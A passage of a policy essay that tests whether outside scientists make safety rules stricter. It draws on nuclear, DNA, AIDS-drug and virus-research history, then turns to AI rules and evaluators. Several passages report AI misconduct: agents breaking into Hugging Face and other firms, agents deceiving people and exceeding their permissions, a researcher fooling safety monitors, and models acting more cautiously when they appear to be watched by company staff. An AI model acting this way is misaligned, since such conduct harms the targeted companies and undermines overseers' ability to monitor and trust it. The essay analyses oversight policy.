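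The Cambridge case comes closer to testing Cotra's claim, because the insiders had already written a shared standard. In the 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, so they voluntarily paused certain experiments and discussed the risks at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, then issued guidelines that sorted laboratories into four levels of containment, from P1 to P4.

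In the summer of 1976, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, which affected work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council also set up a review board. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, none of the nine people appointed was a research scientist, though several worked in public health.

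The City of Cambridge (1976) kept both supporters and opponents of the experiments off the board. Some people had suggested mixing them with neutral citizens, but the city manager thought this would create antagonism. Few outsiders in any field have matched Cotra's description as closely as the board's members, who lived near the laboratories and would have been among the first people at risk from an escaped microbe. They had little to gain from the experiments beyond what any resident of a university town gains.

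After studying the subject for months, the board recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed. Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement". According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the national ones. For example, the committees that oversaw the research had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and workers had to have specific safety training.

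The moratorium was the main burden, lasting into early 1977, longer than the council had first planned. The extra conditions were probably only a small burden on the universities. A citizens' committee continued to oversee the work, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that members of the old board were advising it on how to do so in December 1977. That same month, scientists crowded into a meeting at the NIH to discuss relaxing the national guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977, *Recombinant DNA*). So within a year of the board's report, there was pressure to loosen the national standard, while the city had kept its own oversight.

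The result was stricter than the insiders' standard, as Cotra would predict, but only slightly. In the model of risk cut-offs, outsiders and insiders will both approve the work if they agree that the risk is one in a million, far below either group's cut-off. This may explain the small difference, since the board seems to have become convinced that the risk was small enough under the guidelines. If a panel of outsiders came to believe the same about loss of control, it might also make only modest changes to an AI standard.

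### AIDS drugs

AIDS activists were outsiders for whom a delay in getting new drugs could be fatal. In 1988, the only approved drug for the disease was AZT, which had severe side effects and only postponed death, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). ACT UP, an activist group founded in New York in 1987, wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let patients have new drugs sooner.

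Someone with one year to live who might gain another year from a drug should accept up to a 50 percent risk that it kills them at once, if they care only about how long they live (v and U are both one year in the earlier formula). Someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of at most 1/41, or about 2.4 percent, for the same gain. The activists could therefore reasonably want a much looser rule than a healthy FDA official would choose, even if they agreed about the evidence. The official also had reason to be careful because the victims of a bad drug are usually easier to identify than those of a drug approved too late.

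In October 1988 about 1,500 protesters disrupted the FDA's headquarters. They demanded faster drug approval, free access to drugs after the first phase of human trials, and an end to trials in which some patients unknowingly took a placebo. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, an activist document, called for full voting members from the AIDS community on every decision-making body in the federal AIDS programme, including the FDA's advisory committees.

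AIDS activists won several changes to US drug policy. Under "parallel track", companies could give an experimental drug free to patients outside its clinical trials. Starting in 1989, about 16,000 people took a drug called ddI this way. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 because it slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The trial had not yet shown whether this helped patients live longer or stay healthier. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20* recounts that in 1992 the agency turned this approach into a general rule, called accelerated approval, for drugs against AIDS and other serious diseases.

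Drug companies and senior officials also wanted less regulation, so the activists did not achieve this alone. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* suggests that President George H. W. Bush's interest in deregulation may have prompted the 1992 rule. David Kessler, who became head of the FDA in 1990, later seemed to suggest that the agency would have approved the new drugs in due time without the activists. Peter Staley, a veteran of the movement, told the magazine POZ that this was one-sided, because ACT UP had designed parallel track and many of the reforms came before Kessler arrived.

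Faster access also made it harder to learn how well drugs worked. The benefit of ddI turned out to be modest, and in rare cases the drug caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. Treatment Action Group, whose members came out of the same movement, later argued that a much larger trial could have shown whether the drug worked in six months instead of three years. *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, in The Nation, gives an activist's account of how the campaigners realised that access alone would not save them and that they needed rigorous evidence. Biostatisticians helped them learn to judge trial designs.

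The activists came to care more about evidence even though many of them were still dying of the disease and needed drugs as urgently as ever. They had learned that a quick approval might bring them a drug that hardly worked. By contrast, if a committee approved an AI system that escaped human control, the committee might not get the chance to learn from its mistake.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

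In what is often called gain-of-function research, some virologists change viruses in the laboratory to find out what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In work that became public in 2011 and 2012, two groups produced versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass through the air between ferrets. Researchers then stopped such work for about a year. *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (Undark, 2024) describes an earlier attempt at compromise, in which the microbiologist Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen colleagues recommended publishing the two papers with some details removed.

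The argument resumed in July 2014 after accidents involving smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group (2014), which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, warned that incidents with regulated pathogens had been happening more than twice a week on average. RT Magazine's *Scientists Call for Limit on Creating Dangerous Pathogens* reported that the group wanted to curtail experiments that could create pandemic strains until someone had measured their risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a group that included researchers who did the disputed experiments, replied that such work could be done safely and was essential for understanding disease.

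A pandemic could kill members of either group, but mainly the virologists would lose grants, students and publications if the experiments stopped. Outside scientists and company researchers differ in a similar way in Cotra's argument, but there the stakes are shares rather than careers. Some of the critics might have gained if the experiments stopped. One charter member of the Working Group wrote in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) that the money would be better spent on watching for natural outbreaks, a universal flu vaccine and vaccinating vulnerable people. Researchers in those fields would have welcomed the funds, though the suggestion may still be right.

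On 17 October, three months after the Working Group's statement, the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause in new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was funding them, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). Before the pause, the government had funded these experiments under its ordinary safety rules and some special reviews. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review of risky proposals before funding.

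The affected experiments therefore went more than three years without new federal money, in a field where many researchers depend on it. In *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens* (2014), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called pauses blunt instruments that could have unintended consequences. Imperiale had earlier wanted details removed from the H5N1 papers, so he was willing to restrict research for safety's sake but objected to this way of doing it. That distinction would be easy to miss in a simple count of scientists for and against.

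Nobody has settled whether the benefits justify the risks. Undark reported in 2024 that the risks were still hard to calculate and that scientists still disagreed about the benefits. But the pause gave one side time to make its case. An article in Scientific American argued that scientists had begun discussing the danger a decade earlier, but had stalled while the research continued.

### Stakes, publicity and power

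The table compares the direction that the outsiders' stakes would suggest with what they asked for and what they got.

| Case | Direction their stakes suggest | What they asked for | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling | Stricter | No new operating licences until the problem was solved | Cladding limit cut from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, and a new oxidation limit |
| Cambridge | Stricter | National guidelines with extra conditions | Much the same as they asked for |
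| AIDS drugs | Looser | Access after the first phase of trials, and votes on committees | Wider early access, and approval on early signs of benefit |
| Virus experiments | Stricter | A halt until someone had assessed the risks | A pause in new federal funding, followed by extra review |

In each case, what the outsiders stood to gain or lose predicted whether they pushed for stricter or looser rules. This gives some support to Cotra's reasoning. The AIDS case is the most useful evidence because the activists pressed for looser rules, which they would not have done if outsiders were simply more cautious than insiders by temperament.

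A group's stake in the outcome was a poor predictor of how much the rules changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Cambridge board both had little to gain from speed, but the Union wanted to stop new licences, while the board let the research proceed. Stakes also didn't predict individuals' views very well. Wald and Meselson worked at the same university and disagreed, and scientists at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory gave the agency's critics some of their best evidence.

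Publicity explains the timing better. The AEC's advisers had asked for more research for years, but the chairman asked for the money only after a newspaper reported the failed tests. Critics of the virus experiments had much the same stakes in 2012 as in 2014. In CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, infectious disease expert Michael Osterholm said that work on comparing risks and benefits had languished for two years. The government acted after the laboratory accidents. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* linked the pause to an incident in which as many as 75 government scientists may have been exposed to anthrax.

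Information had more influence on the details of the decisions. Oak Ridge's experiments gave the AEC a reason to choose a lower temperature, and months of study seem to have reassured the citizens of Cambridge. Learning about clinical trials made the AIDS activists more demanding about evidence. Cotra wants outsiders to have more information. These cases suggest that outsiders would use it well, and that it could make them either more or less cautious.

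These changes mattered largely because public bodies already had the power to impose them. The AEC could withhold a licence, the FDA could keep a drug off the market, Cambridge could pass a local law and the NIH could refuse a grant. The outsiders mostly had no vote on the final decision, but they could influence it because these bodies could not easily ignore them. Disagreement among the insiders also helped, and a few outside votes on a committee would likewise matter most when insiders are divided. Shared AI standards that depend on companies' consent would lack the power of enforcement that these outsiders mainly relied on.

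These four cases can't show how often outsiders make rules stricter, because they were chosen for their different outcomes. All four are also well known because the outsiders got a hearing, while campaigns that nobody noticed leave little for historians to study. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to say which way people's stakes should have pushed them. And we can't know whether the AEC would have lowered its limit without the outsiders, or whether the FDA would have approved drugs early under pressure from companies alone.

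Another problem is that the Union of Concerned Scientists, ACT UP and the Cambridge Working Group were all campaigners who joined because they already wanted a change. Their demands may reflect who chose to join as much as what those people had at stake. The outsiders on the board in Cambridge were the only ones chosen for their neutrality, and they changed the insiders' rule less than any of the campaigners' demands would have. This is only one board, and it came to think the danger was manageable, but it is the closest of the four cases to a panel of disinterested scientists invited to help write an AI standard.

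## What outside participation has changed in AI safety rules

Outside scientists have helped to write or check AI safety rules in Brussels, in California and inside the companies. Their work can give the public more evidence, change a written rule, change what a company does, or delay a model's release. So far there are many examples of more evidence, two good examples of a changed rule and a few of a changed company practice. There is no clear example of outsiders delaying a release. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but over concerns that its own researchers had raised. Cotra's claim is about the trade-off between safety and speed, so a delayed release would support it most directly, though a stricter rule could also slow future releases.

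### The EU Code of Practice

The closest thing to a test of her claim was the drafting of a Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act. The Act, passed in 2024, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code spells out how they can do so. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but signing is a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission gave the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts.

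The first draft, in November 2024, listed loss of control as one of six kinds of systemic risk and treated automated AI research as a separate kind. The final version, in July 2025, made loss of control one of four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. It also defined loss of control more fully, to include models that deceive people, resist changes to their goals or improve AI systems by themselves.

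The first draft asked for enough independent expert testing before release but left most of the details open. The final version requires independent evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A company may skip it if the new model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception reflects a real shortage of evaluators but gives companies little reason to help end it.

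When outsiders wrote the final Code, they decided which dangers companies must look for and who should check. They let each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the company has to justify them.

They may have had little choice. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, later led a review titled *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). It found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and listed how to decide whether a risk is acceptable among the open problems. A limit of 1 percent means little if nobody can tell whether a given model is above or below it. The Code also had to stay within the Act, which sets no such limit.

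Both sides lobbied over the drafts. Google and Meta complained in early 2025 that the Code went beyond the law, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. Campaign groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested when the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that separate workshops had given model developers privileged access to the drafters. It is hard to tell which changes came from this pressure and which from the drafters changing their own minds. But the campaigners' main complaint was about discrimination, which again shows that outsiders who want stricter rules may be concerned about risks other than loss of control.

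Much of what the Code requires would probably have happened without it. The Act already obliged developers to evaluate their models, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and say which risks they would consider intolerable. The Code seems to have added a duty to assess loss of control and made outside evaluation the default rather than an option. These changes make the rules somewhat stricter than those the companies had written for themselves. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

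### California's expert report and SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three academics and policy experts to advise California on what to do instead. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against the bill. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and has since joined Anthropic. The people who commented on their draft included Bengio and Narayanan, two outsiders who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is.

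In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They recommended that companies publish information about their systems, that the law protect whistleblowers and third-party evaluators, and that there be a system for reporting harm after release, like those for medicines. They did not recommend a delay, a licence or a maximum level of risk, and they declined to take a position on any particular bill.

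This counts somewhat against Cotra's fifth premise. The group was made up mostly of academic outsiders with no obvious need for AI companies to move fast, yet it asked for evidence where she would expect it to ask for more delay. But the governor had just vetoed a stricter bill and had chosen the group's three leaders himself, so they may have recommended what they thought he would sign. They also wrote a year before the break-ins of 2026. And they argued that the evidence was too thin for firmer rules, so it is unclear what they would want with more evidence.

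The legislature passed SB 53 three months after the report, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The timing suggests that the report influenced the law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill early in 2025 mainly to protect whistleblowers, and he added the transparency requirements in July, a few weeks after the report came out. One of the report's recommendations had less effect. A summer version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use third-party evaluators.

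Without the report, California would probably still have passed some law on AI transparency, because Wiener was determined to try again and Anthropic supported him. Most of the leading companies had already published safety frameworks. SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This change to the rules is documented, but it probably had only a small effect on what the companies do.

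*Trust but Verify* (Singer and twelve co-authors, 2026) reviews the year since California's law passed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives public bodies the power to check. The paper argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California also has no answer yet to AI that automates AI research.

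The Hugging Face break-in shows a gap in incident reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, so it is unclear whether this break-in qualifies. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in August that no independent institution would have discovered OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents if the companies had kept quiet about them.

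### What METR's work added

METR's reports have mostly led to more published evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in February and March 2026 to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down.

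METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, but that METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken drastic action to gain lasting power. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. An AI model does much of that planning in reasoning that monitors can read.

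The public would probably not have learned this otherwise. Companies already let outsiders test some models, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. But those tests came shortly before a release and covered one model at a time. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered the models companies were running internally, whether or not they planned to sell them, and METR hopes to repeat it regularly. The four companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their private information, so a company with something alarming to hide could easily have left.

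The better terms have not become the norm. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic in September, METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version.

METR has also changed how a company argues for its conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not support this. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any reports that the model had automated a whole field of research.

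METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to its criticisms. It had also written up two successive versions of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, according to METR (2026). So outsiders probably improved the reasoning in a safety document. But the model it covered, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on sale, and the document's conclusion stayed the same. If the first report had gone to a regulator that required adequate evidence before release, the same criticism might have delayed the release for weeks.

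### An investigation and a disputed threshold

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, The Decoder reported. About a month later, OpenAI had given independent researchers such a role once. On 26 August it published its own 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

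OpenAI would almost certainly have published something even without the outside investigators. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to confirm its main findings. The investigators added a separate account of how the agents had reasoned and worked together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their assessment informed its own analysis. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's feedback in turn led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

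The most striking change in practice that summer came from a rival's disclosure. Freedman and Hadfield recount that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Companies learning from each other is the first benefit Cotra expects from evidence transparency, and in this case it required no outside scientists.

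METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), addressed speed more directly. METR interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

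The number matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when capabilities grow twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in its stock market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. This was her own opinion, and she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts.

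Here an outside scientist and a company read much the same evidence, and the outsider reached the more alarming conclusion, as Cotra's argument predicts. This is only one example, and the outsider was Cotra, so it proves little. Both readings are defensible, because the range runs from 1.1 to 2.9. But the disagreement shows why it matters who applies a rule as well as who writes it. Anthropic wrote this threshold, measures its own progress against it and decides when it has reached it, and it can proceed even if METR publishes a different view.

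The assessment did affect the public debate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it led many people to expect faster progress. It also prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the earlier disputes over reactors and viruses, such publicity often came before a change in the rules. But Anthropic had published its own warning first, so some of the calls for regulation would probably have come without METR.

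### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access much like that of employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The open letter on embedded evaluators came six days later, so it can't have caused either. Its signatories were trying to influence what these commitments would mean in practice. They asked for the same access as a company's senior risk staff, several evaluators with different expertise, and the freedom to report how evaluators and employees disagree. None of their five conditions concerns the pace of development or how much risk is acceptable.

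OpenAI then wrote its own terms for safety assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four priority areas and seven principles on 22 September, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors.

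Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

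Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. It says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares some of the letter's requests with what Transluce and Apollo got.

| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
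|---|---|
| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Transluce gets selected models, tests and documents, and OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redactions only for a few critical interests, and only for a limited time | OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information |
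| Unfiltered communication with the company's board | Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| No reward that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

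Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction seems especially serious for loss of control, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce had been inside OpenAI in June on these terms and had seen warning signs in that prototype, it could have told the company and its board committee, but not the public or the outside scientists who might help write a standard.

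More access to a company may lead outside evaluators to think like its employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need above all to talk to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also warned that auditors who go to the staff drinks on Friday night will find it hard to criticise their new friends.

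Models may also behave differently with insiders. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce described tests in which models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to be on an AI company's staff. The effects were small on average. If they grow, an evaluator working inside the company could see better behaviour than the public does.

The pilots are a documented change in company practice, but it is less clear whom to credit. OpenAI presents them as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on testing for deception, and some outside testing would have continued anyway. The pressure after Hugging Face probably explains most of the rest. The letter mainly influenced the disclosure rules. Transluce, for example, will report its conditions using the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard and publish which requests OpenAI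 turned down. That gives outsiders bargaining power when the two sides negotiate a longer assessment for early 2027. Transluce is only starting now and Apollo's work will take months, so it is too early to look for an effect on any release.

### Who would sit on a standards body

These outsiders advise, investigate or draft, and apart from the EU's drafters none has had much power over a common rule. A new standards body could change that. CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing one that would test advanced models before release (summarised in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested such a body in July, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The companies have not announced who would govern the new body.

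Outsiders would gain a lot from a faithful copy of FINRA. Its by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from within it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong. In the earlier example of a committee with seven company members, outsiders needed eight seats to get the limit they wanted. A board like FINRA's would give them those seats, and companies couldn't leave when they lost a vote.

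An AI body that shared only FINRA's name could work very differently. FINRA's member companies fund it, and an AI version that companies funded, staffed and could quit would have the weaknesses of any voluntary standard. Even a majority of outside governors might change little if the companies picked people who share their views on how fast to develop AI. Governors from outside the industry could as easily be retired executives, lawyers or former officials as scientists.

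Elon Musk has proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models. The testers would need little training, and Cotra thinks rivalry makes competitors good at catching each other's faults. The proposal would give outside scientists no role. Each company would have good reason to report that a competitor's model is dangerous, but all of them would benefit from keeping the common standard loose enough for their own models to pass.

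Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as an obligation for companies to fix the problems testers find. Whether a failed test stops a release may therefore matter more than who runs the test.

### What the bills in Congress would give outsiders

Three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

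The FRONTIER Act gives private outsiders the largest role. Its licensed verifiers would check whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, hope this will create a market for safety experts who don't work for AI companies. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such verifiers. OpenAI also backs the bill. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers would largely judge a company against a framework it wrote itself. They could make companies more honest about meeting their own cut-offs without lowering them.

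The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A deadlock would therefore block release, just as it would have blocked training under the committee that had to agree before training could start. But officials would make the decision, and outside scientists would have a say only if the officials asked them. The requirement would also do little about models used only internally, like the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack.

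The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the trade-off that Cotra describes. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Government scientists count as outsiders in her argument, and under this bill their findings could directly inform a decision about pace. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace that METR estimated, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.
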